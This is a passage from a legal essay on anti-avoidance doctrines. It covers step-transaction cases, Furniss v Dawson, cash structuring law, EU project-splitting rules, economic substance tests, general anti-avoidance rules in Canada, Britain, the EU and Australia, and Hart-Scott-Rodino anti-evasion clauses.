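The Penrod family's deal looks almost the same in form. Jack Penrod, two of his brothers and a brother-in-law owned companies that ran sixteen McDonald's restaurants in Florida. On 15 May 1975 they exchanged the companies for 106,464 shares, and on 12 January 1976 they sold about 90% of those shares for roughly $60 each. This time the tax authority wanted the steps joined, which would make the family owe tax on the whole gain for 1975. It argued that Jack had always planned to sell the shares to pay for a rival chain, Wuv's, which he incorporated the day after the merger closed.

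Simpson found that the family had not intended to sell when they received the shares, so the steps failed both the end result and the interdependence tests. He did not have to decide whether the lack of a binding commitment would have been enough by itself. McDonald's had proposed paying in shares, and Jack had never asked for cash. Jack estimated in his notes that he needed $1.5 million for thirty Wuv's restaurants, and in October he arranged to borrow $2 million, planning to keep about that much in McDonald's shares as security. The other three men kept working for McDonald's and hoped for franchises, until relations worsened and McDonald's dismissed one of them.

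This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The family could have demanded the right to sell in August, when the price was about $44, but they waited until it reached $58 in November. Simpson took the delay as a sign that they had not planned to sell, though he admitted he did not know the reason for it. People who had always meant to sell might also have waited for a better price. The bargaining separates the cases more clearly. Garb and Stern would not have accepted the shares without a way to sell them, whereas Jack's lawyer had asked for the right to register the shares for sale because he did so in every such deal.

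In 1998 the Treasury changed the rule about keeping a stake, so sales like these to outsiders usually no longer make the merger taxable. The tests survive, although courts still confuse them with other doctrines. Sancilio (2016) found that the economic substance doctrine, as Congress defined it in 2010, covers some versions of the step-transaction doctrine but not others. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the trial court had blended the two doctrines. The trial court had to decide whether the sale of a note and a $24 million payment to its buyer were parts of one transaction by asking what the parties intended from the outset, without considering whether the transaction had economic substance.

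### Courts may join steps but not invent them

Philip Grove held most of the shares in a construction company that paid no dividends. Nearly every year from 1954, he gave some of his shares to his old university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and kept a lifetime right to any income from the gift. A year or two after each gift, the university offered the shares to the company, which bought them back. The university then invested the money on the advice of Grove's investment adviser and paid Grove the income.

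In *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), the tax authority argued that Grove was using the university to get money out of his company untaxed. It wanted to treat the company as having bought the shares from Grove, and Grove as having then given the university cash, which would have added $29,000 to his taxable income for 1963 and $25,800 for 1964. The Second Circuit rejected this treatment by two votes to one. The gifts were complete and irrevocable, the university had not agreed to offer the shares back, and the company was free to decline them. Chief Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that the government was replacing two real transactions with two fictional ones and, quoting an earlier court, that the step-transaction doctrine "cannot generate events which never took place".

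Judge James Oakes dissented. By 1963 the university had offered back every batch of shares, and a cautious university treasurer would hardly keep stock in a risky private company. Grove controlled the company's decision to buy. Oakes thought that a pattern so regular needed no written agreement behind it. This is a persuasive argument about intention, and it might well satisfy the end result test. But it doesn't answer Kaufman's other point, that even if Grove expected every repurchase, the university owned the shares when the company bought them and received the money.

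The U.S. Tax Court applied the same limit to a much larger deal in *Esmark, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1988). Esmark, a conglomerate, wanted to sell its energy business and buy back about half of its own shares. The oil company Mobil, which wanted the energy business, bought some 11.9 million Esmark shares from the public at $60 each, then exchanged them for most of the shares in Esmark's energy subsidiary. Esmark admitted that it had chosen this route mainly for the tax benefit, since a cash sale would have left it with a taxable gain of about $453 million. The tax authority wanted to treat the deal as a cash sale to Mobil followed by Esmark's purchase of its own shares. But Esmark had never received Mobil's money, and thousands of its shareholders had each decided whether to sell to Mobil. Judge Mary Ann Cohen ruled for Esmark, finding that the government's version replaced the real steps with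 invented ones.

Both rulings are consistent with *Court Holding*. In that case, the Supreme Court attributed the Millers' sale to their company because the company itself had negotiated the price and taken the deposit.

### Furniss v Dawson

British judges faced the same problem in the *Ramsay* line of cases. In one of them, the Dawson family had agreed in 1971 to sell its clothing business to a company called Wood Bastow for £152,000. Selling for cash would have made the family liable for capital gains tax immediately, but exchanging their shares for shares in another company would not. So they set up a company in the Isle of Man, Greenjacket, and exchanged their shares in the business for shares in Greenjacket. Greenjacket at once sold the business to Wood Bastow and kept the money.

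The lower courts let the arrangement stand. They thought *Ramsay* applied only to schemes whose steps cancelled each other out, and this one had lasting effects because Greenjacket continued to exist and hold the proceeds. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984). Lord Fraser treated the exchange and the sale together as a disposal by the family to Wood Bastow for cash.

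Later courts have often quoted Lord Brightman's two requirements from *Furniss v Dawson*. There must be a "pre-ordained series of transactions", and it must contain steps with no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. He added that such a step may still have a business effect, as inserting Greenjacket did, and that the parties need not be bound by contract to complete the series. His approach is therefore much closer to the end result test than to the binding commitment test, though it adds a requirement about the inserted step's purpose.

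The court in *Furniss* also came closer than the court in *Court Holding* to inventing an event, because the family never received the cash. The best defence of the result is that the Dawsons arranged the sale to Wood Bastow themselves, before Greenjacket existed, and then owned the company that held the money. Grove, by contrast, had given his shares to a university he did not control.

The House of Lords limited the principle four years later in *Craven v White* (1988). The owners of a company had exchanged their shares in the same way while negotiating with a buyer, who might have withdrawn. By three votes to two, the judges held that the exchange and the sale count as one step only if the sale was practically certain at the time of the exchange. The owners therefore won, even though the sale went through.

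That gave scheme designers a reason to add a little uncertainty. In a case decided in 2004, the insurer Scottish Provident had used a pair of options on government bonds to create a loss on paper. The options would normally cancel each other out, but there was a small chance that the bond price would fall below 90 and that the parties would not exercise them together. Taxation (2004), a professional magazine, explained that the House of Lords found the companies had chosen 90 to create that chance. The risk had no commercial reason and was part of the scheme, so the judges treated the two options as one transaction and found no real loss. This seems right, because otherwise anyone could defeat the principle by adding a small gamble.

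In *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), Lord Nicholls warned against treating Lord Brightman's two requirements as conditions for every case, because *Ramsay* was about reading a statute for its purpose. That approach need not be confined to tax, and the Court of Appeal had already applied it to a farm tenancy. The landowner had granted a tenancy to his wife, who sublet the land to the farmer, so that the farmer would not have a tenant's legal protection against eviction. According to Estates Gazette, the majority looked at the two grants together and held that the farmer had a protected tenancy. One judge dissented because he saw nothing unlawful in the arrangement.

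### Three deposits of $9,000

Structuring means splitting an activity into pieces that each stay below a legal threshold. The best-known example concerns cash. American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to look for tax evasion and the proceeds of crime. Suppose someone has $27,000 in cash and pays it in as three deposits of $9,000. Whether the bank must report them depends on where and when the deposits take place:

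| How the $27,000 arrives | Report of a large cash transaction | What each bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, one day | Required if the bank knows that the deposits are for the same person, even at different branches | A total of $27,000 |
| One bank, three days | None, because no day's total exceeds $10,000 | Three deposits just under the threshold |
| Three banks, one day | None | A single deposit of $9,000 |

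The requirement to add up a day's deposits is an aggregation rule, which combines related pieces before comparing them with a threshold. It applies only to the bank, and only if the bank knows that the deposits are connected. Before 1986, no provision expressly prohibited customers from splitting up the money. Some courts still convicted customers who did so, for causing the bank to fail to report. Others, including the First Circuit in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), refused because Congress had placed the reporting duty on banks alone. In 1986, Congress enacted what is now 31 U.S.C. 5324, which forbids anyone to structure a transaction to evade the reporting requirement.

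A customer who divides the $27,000 for that purpose commits the offence in every row of the table, including the first, where the plan fails and the bank reports the full amount. The money does not have to come from a crime. But a shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it each evening is not evading the reporting rule.

In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack. When he brought $100,000 in cash, the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment but not a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank.

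A jury convicted Waldemar Ratzlaf of structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank report, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The statute then punished only people who "willfully" violated the ban on structuring. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that anyone who structures transactions already intends to evade a report, so "willfully" had to require something more, namely knowledge that structuring is illegal. She added that people may have innocent reasons to split up their cash. A business owner, for example, might hope to avoid a tax audit. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, and that Ratzlaf knew about the reports and had set out to prevent them.

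Congress sided with Blackmun that September. It gave the ban its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reporting requirement and split the money to avoid it, but they no longer have to prove that the person knew splitting it was a crime. The change made convictions easier and exposed more people who had done little wrong. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small Mexican restaurant in Iowa. Her mother had told her that deposits under $10,000 saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, and in 2019 Congress barred the agency from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

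Even below the threshold, a bank must also report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. It normally has thirty days to do so and must not tell the customer. This duty covers the three-day version of the example, which the daily total misses. However, in October 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes office and the banking regulators told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report.

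### Forests planted by different owners

European environmental law addresses the splitting of projects even where nobody planned it. A 1985 directive requires member states to ensure that projects likely to have significant environmental effects are assessed before they begin. States could set size thresholds for many kinds of project, and Ireland chose 70 hectares for new forests and 50 hectares for peat extraction.

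In 1999, the European Court of Justice held in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96) that these thresholds broke the directive, because Ireland had left developers able to defeat its purpose by splitting projects. For forests, Ireland did add together adjoining land that the same applicant had planted within three years. The court found this insufficient because several developers, encouraged by public grants, could each plant less than 70 hectares side by side and together cover a large area without any assessment. For peat, Ireland did not deny that no extraction project had ever been assessed, although small-scale digging had become mechanised and far more intensive.

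The developers in that example need not have known one another. Their projects counted as one because of their combined effect on the same landscape, which is not a ground for combining steps under any of the American tests. But no developer faced a penalty, because the judgment was against Ireland, which had to write a better rule. The court later dealt with deliberate splitting in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (2008). Madrid had divided the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road into separate projects, and the court told the Spanish judge to check whether the city should have assessed them together.

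### Plan, link and vantage point

A judge or an official can treat separate pieces as one only if something connects the people behind them, usually a single actor or a shared plan, and something also links the pieces themselves. In *Klauer*, the same landowners dealt with the same buyer, but the options lacked that second link because each worked without the others. Where the harm comes from the total, as with Irish forests, a legislature can reasonably drop the need for a common plan and rely on the link between the pieces alone. Punishing a person on that basis would be much harsher, which is why section 5324 requires a purpose of evasion.

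Someone also has to be able to see the steps together. In a tax case, an auditor can demand the contracts and memos years later and put them in order. A bank has to judge at the time, from its own records. If the $27,000 is split among three banks, the deposits are still linked and part of one plan, but no bank sees more than $9,000. An AI company has the same difficulty when it receives only some parts of a request that a user has divided.

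American law reduces the problem by sending every bank's reports to one Treasury office and by letting banks share information about suspected money laundering. But that office sees only what banks report, and three unremarkable deposits may produce no reports at all. It also has many reports to read. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million on large cash transactions and 4.6 million on suspicious activity.

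## Testing what the arrangement changed and why it was made

After identifying a rule's purpose and deciding which steps belong together, a judge still has to ask what the arrangement changed apart from the tax bill and why the parties made it. American courts developed tests for both questions, which Congress later wrote into section 7701(o). Canada, Britain, the European Union and Australia have their own general rules against tax avoidance. All of them tolerate some tax planning, but they differ in how strong a tax motive they allow and in who has to prove what.

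### The American two-part test

Preng, Webber and Vasquez quote section 7701(o) in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*. Where the economic substance doctrine is relevant (a condition that American judges still dispute), a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" for it apart from that tax.

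The first part of the test covers things an outsider can check, such as money at risk, new debts, and rights gained or lost, and the second covers the taxpayer's reasons. An investor who takes a real risk only to obtain a deduction passes only the first part. Someone who sincerely expects a profit from trades that cancel each other out may pass only the second. Before Congress required both parts in 2010, some courts upheld a transaction that passed either one, some required both, and others treated the two as factors in a single judgment.

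Taxpayers often defend a scheme by pointing to the profit they hoped to make. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) notes that the codified doctrine sets a standard for that argument. A court may count the expected profit only if its present value, after fees and other costs, is substantial compared with the present value of the expected tax benefit. Congress did not set a percentage, but a promoter can no longer justify a scheme that lacks substance by adding a bank deposit that earns a little interest.

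### A bank that rented its own headquarters

A transaction can save tax and still have substance. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), Worthen Bank in Arkansas wanted to build a new headquarters before a rival built one across the street. State law capped the interest Worthen could pay on the bonds it planned to sell, and its regulators' staff would not support so large an investment in its own premises. The regulators accepted a sale and leaseback, provided that an independent party owned the building and the bank had an option to buy it back.

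The Frank Lyon Company, a home furnishings distributor whose chairman sat on the bank's board, won the deal over several investment firms. Lyon bought the building during construction for no more than $7,640,000. It put in $500,000 and borrowed the other $7,140,000 from the insurer New York Life. It then leased the building to the bank for 25 years at a rent equal to the mortgage payments. On four dates the bank could buy the building for the unpaid mortgage plus Lyon's $500,000 with 6% interest. As owner, Lyon deducted depreciation and the mortgage interest.

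The Commissioner of Internal Revenue argued that Lyon had lent the bank $500,000 and was passing the bank's payments on to New York Life. On that view, the bank owned the building and Lyon owed another $236,596 in tax for 1969.

Lyon won by seven votes to two. Justice Harry Blackmun gave particular weight to the debt. Only Lyon had signed the notes, so it would have had to pay New York Life if the bank failed, and the mortgage was almost twice Lyon's shareholders' equity. The regulators' demands explained why the deal had three parties. The government would also lose little revenue, if any, because the bank could have claimed the same depreciation by keeping the building. Lyon had considered its deductions when it made its offer, but Blackmun did not think that was a reason to refuse them, since tax laws "affect the shape of nearly every business transaction".

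Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, considered what Lyon stood to gain or lose on the building itself. If the bank used its option, Lyon would get back $500,000 plus interest whether the building had risen or fallen in value, as a lender would. Stevens noted that another bidder, Goldman Sachs, had proposed a buyback price based on market value, which would have given the investor a real stake. This is a strong argument about who owned the building, but a weaker argument that the arrangement changed nothing, because a lender of $500,000 doesn't normally take on a further $7 million of debt to make the loan.

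*Frank Lyon* illustrates the difference between a transaction that is merely tax-efficient and one that lacks substance. Worthen needed a headquarters and could not finance one in the usual way, so the deal would have had a purpose even without the tax advantage. Liberty Global, by contrast, admitted that the first three steps of Project Soy had no substantial purpose besides tax. Some later courts went further than *Frank Lyon* and required sale-leasebacks to show a profit before tax. In a law review note, Hodge criticised this test as too narrow because it ignores the wider economic and social benefits of such financing.

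### Canada's three questions

In 1988, Canada's Parliament enacted a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which removes the benefit of any arrangement that abuses the tax rules, without listing the arrangements. Parliament had been closing loopholes one at a time, but each fix made the tax law longer and opened new loopholes. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was $1.2 billion below the forecast, and officials mainly blamed companies' unexpected use of losses from other years.

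The rule is in section 245 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985). Justice Malcolm Rowe restated its three questions in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023):

1. Did the taxpayer obtain a tax benefit? A court may compare the arrangement with what the taxpayer might reasonably have done otherwise.
2. Was there an avoidance transaction, meaning one with a sufficiently strong tax purpose? In a series of transactions, a single such step is enough.
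3. Was it abusive, because its result frustrated the rationale of the provisions involved?

The taxpayer has to disprove the benefit and the tax purpose. The government has to prove the abuse, which must be clear.

Deans Knight began as Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug research business in British Columbia. It had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but no profits to use them against. A Canadian company can carry losses forward to later years. Under section 111(5), it loses that right if someone acquires control of it, unless it continues the same or a similar business. Courts had long taken control to mean enough votes to elect most of the board, so Matco, a venture capital firm, arranged never to hold that many votes.

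Forbes moved its business into a new parent company and left the losses behind in a shell. Matco paid nearly $3 million for debt convertible into 35% of the shell's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares. Under the contract, the shell could do almost nothing without Matco's consent except consider a business opportunity that Matco would find. The contract could have amounted to control if every shareholder had been a party. Partly to prevent that, Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through his own company before the others signed.

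The opportunity came from a fund manager that wanted to buy high-yield corporate debt. The shell took the fund manager's name, raised just over $100 million from the public, and used nearly $65 million of the old deductions and credits to reduce tax on its new income. The tax at stake was about $21.6 million, according to Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023).

Only the third question reached the Supreme Court, which ruled for the government seven to one. Rowe distinguished how a provision works from why Parliament enacted it. This provision used a voting test, and Parliament enacted it to stop unrelated buyers from taking over a company to set its losses against income from another business. The shell now had new shareholders, assets and business, and only the tax deductions linked it to the old company.

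Justice Suzanne Côté pointed out in dissent that Parliament knew of a looser test, based on influence in practice, and had used it elsewhere in the Act, but chose voting control here. She reasoned that if drafters leave a highly foreseeable gap in a specific anti-avoidance rule, they probably meant to leave it. Rowe answered that Parliament had chosen the voting test because it is clearer, which helps the large majority of companies whose share sales have nothing to do with tax. He also pointed to neighbouring provisions that are not limited to votes, which would be odd if Parliament cared only about votes.

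Rowe's explanation is more convincing. It also implies, though his reply does not emphasize this, that a precise line gives much less protection to people who design a transaction to stop just short of it than to people who end up near it for other reasons.

Parliament strengthened section 245 in 2024. Under the Government of Canada's earlier text, a transaction escaped at the second question if the taxpayer had undertaken it primarily for genuine non-tax purposes. Now the rule can apply if the tax benefit was one of the main purposes. Parliament also made a significant lack of economic substance "an important consideration that tends to indicate" abuse, and listed three possible signs of it:

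- The taxpayer's chances of gain and loss stay almost the same, for example because the money goes round in a circle.
- The expected tax benefit exceeds the expected return apart from tax.
- The entire purpose, or almost all of it, was to obtain the tax benefit.

These signs do not settle the third question. A new preamble adds that the rule does not prevent people from obtaining benefits that Parliament contemplated.

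### Britain's double reasonableness

The *Finance Act 2013* gave Britain a general anti-abuse rule. It applies to "tax arrangements", meaning arrangements for which it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), describes this as a low threshold in its *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020). The arrangements must also be abusive, which is a much higher threshold. They are abusive only if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions.

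Tax lawyers call this double reasonableness, because the judge decides whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if the opposite opinion is a reasonable one to hold. The Act requires judges to consider whether the results fit the principles and policy of the provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming. HMRC has to prove the abuse, and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion.

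HMRC's guidance gives the example of a hairdresser, who may consider tax when choosing whether to trade alone, join a partnership or set up a company. But if a company with losses enters complex transactions to "sell" those losses to an unconnected company with profits, it has set out to frustrate the rules against such sales, and HMRC says nobody could regard that as reasonable.

That example is close to what happened in *Deans Knight*, where the trial judge and Côté both found no abuse. Their opinions would make HMRC's case harder if a similar arrangement came before a British court, because the British test depends on whether a reasonable person could defend the arrangement. However, the two judges were answering a somewhat different question, about the rationale of one Canadian provision.

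### The European principle of abuse

The European Court of Justice set out its main test in *Halifax* (2006), a case about value added tax (VAT). Businesses can normally reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases. Banks reclaim little of it because most of their services are exempt, and Halifax, a British bank, could reclaim less than 5%. When it wanted to build call centres, it routed the work through subsidiaries that could reclaim the VAT in full.

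The court accepted that the transactions between the companies were real supplies for VAT purposes, even if their only aim was to save tax. It then held that abuse has two elements. The arrangement must meet the formal conditions of the provisions but produce a tax advantage contrary to their purpose, and objective factors must show that its "essential aim" was to obtain that advantage. If a national court finds both, it must restore the position that would have existed without the abusive transactions. Two years later, in *Part Service* (2008), the court held that the tax advantage need only be the principal aim, not the sole one.

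Since 2019, EU member states have had to apply Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive to company taxes. It requires them to ignore an arrangement if a tax advantage was its main purpose or one of its main purposes, the advantage defeats the object or purpose of the tax law, and the arrangement is "not genuine". An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. The directive therefore requires a weaker tax purpose than *Halifax* did, but partly offsets this by also requiring that the arrangement not be genuine.

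### Australia's Part IVA

Australia's rule is Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936. Parliament added it in 1981, after the High Court, the country's highest court, had read an older clause so narrowly that it rarely applied. Part IVA applies where someone took part in a scheme for the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit for a taxpayer. A court judges that purpose from eight listed matters, including the scheme's form and substance, its timing, and any change in the taxpayer's financial position.

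In *Spotless Services* (1996), Australia's High Court held that a company can act rationally to make money and still be acting mainly to avoid tax. The company had A$40 million to invest and deposited it in the Cook Islands, where it earned less interest than it would have in Australia. Because Australia exempted that interest, the company expected to have more left after tax than from an Australian deposit. The lower courts ruled for the company, but the High Court found that the company's dominant purpose was to obtain the tax benefit.

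Whether Part IVA applies depends almost entirely on the purpose of the scheme and on a comparison with what would have happened without it. Part IVA does not apply to some benefits that come from choices the Act expressly offers, but unlike the Canadian, British and European rules, it has no separate test of whether the result frustrates the law's purpose. Some taxpayers argued that without the tax benefit they would have done nothing, and so would have owed no extra tax. In 2013 Parliament told courts to disregard the tax result when working out what the taxpayer would have done instead.

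### Purpose without mind-reading

In *Gregory*, the U.S. Supreme Court set Mrs Gregory's tax motive aside and then relied on the object of her plan. Modern general anti-avoidance rules mostly avoid that difficulty by judging purpose objectively. A court looks at whether the arrangement would have gone ahead without the tax advantage, or whether someone reshaped an ordinary deal to change its tax result significantly. HMRC's guidance says that asking what the taxpayer actually intended is neither necessary nor appropriate. Taking tax advice is not, by itself, evidence of a tax purpose.

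The second part of the American test is worded more subjectively, because it depends on the taxpayer's own purpose. In practice judges infer that purpose from planning memos, the sequence of events and the economics of the deal, so the difference is smaller than it looks. An advantage of an objective test is that a taxpayer cannot win with a well-rehearsed story. But a court applying one can also attribute to people a purpose they never had, although HMRC expects this to be very rare.

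| Rule | What triggers it | Tax purpose required | Is purpose judged objectively? | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 7701(o) | No meaningful economic change, or no substantial non-tax purpose | No set level; the taxpayer needs a substantial purpose apart from tax | Partly | Normally the taxpayer |
| Canada, section 245 | A tax benefit obtained through misuse or abuse of the provisions | One of the main purposes | Yes | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose; government on abuse |
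| Britain, general anti-abuse rule | Arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable | Main, or one of the main | Yes | HMRC |
| EU, *Halifax* | An advantage contrary to the provisions' purpose | Essential or principal aim | Yes | Depends on national rules of evidence |
| EU, Article 6 | A non-genuine arrangement that defeats the tax law's purpose | Main, or one of the main | Largely, from all the facts | Depends on national law |
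| Australia, Part IVA | A scheme that produces a tax benefit | Sole or dominant | Yes | Taxpayer |

### One scheme under every rule

Suppose a manufacturing company pays a promoter $100,000 for a six-week series of trades. The trades offset one another, so the company risks almost nothing, and it expects to make $20,000 on them before tax and the fee. On paper, the trades create a large loss, which cuts the company's tax by $1 million. The company therefore expects to end up $80,000 worse off before tax and $920,000 better off after it. The law allows deductions for losses to help businesses that have really lost money.

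The scheme fails every one of these tests. In the United States, it barely changes the company's economic position, and the $20,000 gain could not count in its favour because the fee turns it into an $80,000 loss. Even without the fee, the gain would be only 2% of the tax saved. In Canada, all three signs of missing substance are present, and deducting a loss that nobody suffered defeats the purpose of the relief. A British judge would find it hard to imagine a reasonable defence of the scheme. The trades are not genuine under Article 6, and a court applying the *Halifax* test would find that they produce an advantage contrary to the law's purpose and that their essential aim is to save tax. In Australia, saving tax is plainly the dominant purpose.

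The results differ when the facts are less one-sided. With the same figures, the $1 million might instead come from an extra deduction that the legislature offers for buying low-emission machinery, which the company really buys and uses. The tax benefit would still be fifty times the profit, but Canadian, British and European law would normally allow it because the company did what the legislature wanted. The company would be less secure in Australia, because its main purpose might still be to get the tax benefit, and Part IVA has no separate test of whether the legislature wanted the result.

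American law is uncertain here too. The congressional staff who explained the 2010 Act wrote that it was not meant to disallow tax credits for activity that Congress wanted to encourage. But that argument failed in *Chemoil* (2023), according to Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2024), a law firm's review of three rulings. A fuel company had claimed credits for mixing alcohol into fuel, and a New York court said that the economic substance doctrine has no "categorical exceptions".

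Suppose instead that the company in the paper-loss example builds the trades into the financing of a warehouse that it needs and that should earn $3 million. Saving $1 million of tax may not be the dominant purpose of the whole project, but it is probably one of the main purposes. That could be enough in Canada (since 2024), in Britain and under Article 6, if the arrangement also meets their other conditions. An Australian court would first have to decide whether the scheme is the whole purchase or only the trades. In *Hart* (2004), the High Court applied Part IVA to a specially designed home loan, even though the borrowers plainly needed to borrow. HMRC's guidance likewise lets officials look at one part of a larger arrangement, so that a taxpayer cannot make a tax purpose seem minor by attaching it to a commercial deal. Officials must still consider the rest of the deal when deciding whether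 that part is abusive.

If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. In Australia that is the company, which must show another dominant purpose, while in Britain it is HMRC, which must prove abuse. Britain's double reasonableness test also favours the taxpayer, because a scheme that most experts dislike is still allowed if some can reasonably defend it.

### How predictable the results have been

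Judges have often disagreed about the same facts. Lyon won at trial, lost on appeal and won in the Supreme Court. Deans Knight won at trial and then lost twice. Baker McKenzie found that US courts were still merging the two parts of section 7701(o) into one broad inquiry, as some had done before Congress separated them, and gave the trial court in Liberty Global's case as its main example. In a later article, Baker McKenzie (2026) argued that *Liberty Global*, *Patel* and another recent decision had turned a narrow provision into something closer to a GAAR. The firm has an interest in the question because it advises the kind of companies that lose these cases. But *Bridging Legal Doctrine and Data Science* (Jagła, 2026) similarly finds that vague criteria for "artificial arrangements" have led courts to apply EU law inconsistently.

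Reported cases probably make the rules look less predictable than they are, because people rarely litigate when the answer is obvious. The paper-loss scheme above would fail under every rule, and a hairdresser who sets up a company would be safe under all of them. Most of the uncertainty is about arrangements designed to come close to the limit of what the rules allow.

The objection from legal certainty is that people should be able to learn what they owe before they act. In the *Duke of Westminster* case of 1936, the British judge Lord Tomlin upheld the same freedom to reduce one's tax that Hand had accepted in Mrs Gregory's case. A GAAR makes that freedom less certain, because a court states a provision's rationale only after the taxpayer has complied with its words. Côté thought that the majority's approach in *Deans Knight* invited "unbounded judicial discretion", and Ding (2023) wrote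 in *Blurred Lines* that the ruling paved the way to a "results-driven" rule.

Rowe accepted that a general rule brings some uncertainty, but replied that Parliament had weighed this when it wrote the three questions, which protect anyone without a tax purpose and require the government to show clear abuse. The rule also affects few transactions, most of them planned by people with expert advice. Deans Knight had warned investors in its prospectus that the tax authority might successfully challenge the losses.

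The prospectus shows that the company knew there was a risk, but not that it could have predicted the outcome. This matters less because the company could have avoided the risk by starting the investment business in a new company and paying the ordinary tax. Someone who buys a legal result close to the limit of what the law allows can fairly be left to bear the risk of losing it. This argument is much weaker for a rule that punishes. In *Halifax*, the European Court of Justice held that a finding of abuse leads to repayment and not to a penalty, because a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

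## Anti-evasion clauses in safety, security and competition law

When a court strikes down a tax scheme, the taxpayer pays the tax, usually with interest, and the government ends up roughly where it would have been. The harm from evading rules that protect people is harder to undo. A court cannot remove exhaust fumes that people have breathed in, or take back what a rival state learned with computers it should never have had. Safety, security and competition laws therefore often require a test, a licence or a notification in advance. Someone who evades such a duty may do no harm, but officials lose the chance to check beforehand.

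### Twenty hardware stores

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large acquisition must notify the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department and wait for a review. Since 1978, the rules under the Act have included a one-sentence clause against evasion, 16 CFR 801.90. If the parties use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", officials must disregard it and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

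An official example in the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010) concerns a seller who owns twenty hardware stores, each in its own company. The buyer will pay $60 million for the chain, and the parties must report any deal above $50 million (a figure that the government adjusts over time). They sign five contracts, each for four stores at $12 million, and complete them on successive days. No contract reaches the threshold, and stores already sold do not count towards the next contract's value. Because the parties apparently split the sale to avoid filing, the clause treats it as one purchase, which they must report.

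To establish a transaction's purpose, the Federal Trade Commission asks whether the parties would have chosen the same form without the duty to file and wait. A legitimate business reason does not help them if the benefit came from not waiting. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes a deal between Canon and Toshiba in which such a reason did not help. In March 2016 Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed to record the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended that month, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options on almost all of the voting shares. A company created for the deal held the remaining voting shares until Canon had clearance and exercised its options in December.

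The agencies alleged that Canon had actually bought the business in March, because the new company had nothing to gain or lose from it. Each side paid a $2.5 million penalty in 2019. Together the penalties came to less than 0.1 per cent of the price, which is unlikely to deter a company that wants to close a deal quickly. The FTC acted sooner in November 2025, when the drug maker Novo Nordisk proposed to pay $6 billion for a rival, Metsera, before filing. It warned both companies in writing that the plan resembled Canon's. Pfizer eventually bought Metsera.

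HSF Kramer also describes older cases, in which investors had banks buy shares on their behalf so that each holding stayed below the threshold. All the lawsuits it describes ended in settlements, so no judge had to decide how far the clause reaches. The firm argues that the clause does not cover a deal priced just below the threshold, even if the parties chose the price for that reason. This seems right as long as the price is genuine, because an official who disregards the deal's form still finds a purchase below the threshold. However, under the Federal Trade Commission's "but for" question alone, the clause would seem to cover such a deal. The FTC has withdrawn staff advice that a special dividend, which can lower a company's price by paying cash to its owners before the sale, could never be an avoidance device.

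Nvidia's deal with Groq tests that limit. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired its founder, president and core engineers. The companies did not file an HSR notification. FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules, and the Act does not cover hiring. In September 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department was examining whether the companies had chosen this structure to avoid review.

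HSF Kramer thinks the clause does not apply, because Groq still runs a business and can license its technology to others. Two US senators had argued in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia that the licence is worth much less to anyone else now that Groq's key engineers work for Nvidia. Their argument is a good reason to investigate the deal's effect on competition, which the agencies may do even when no filing was required. It is a weaker reason to penalise Nvidia for not filing, since FTC staff decided that such licences do not count. The staff could change that position for future deals.

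### Buying through a friend

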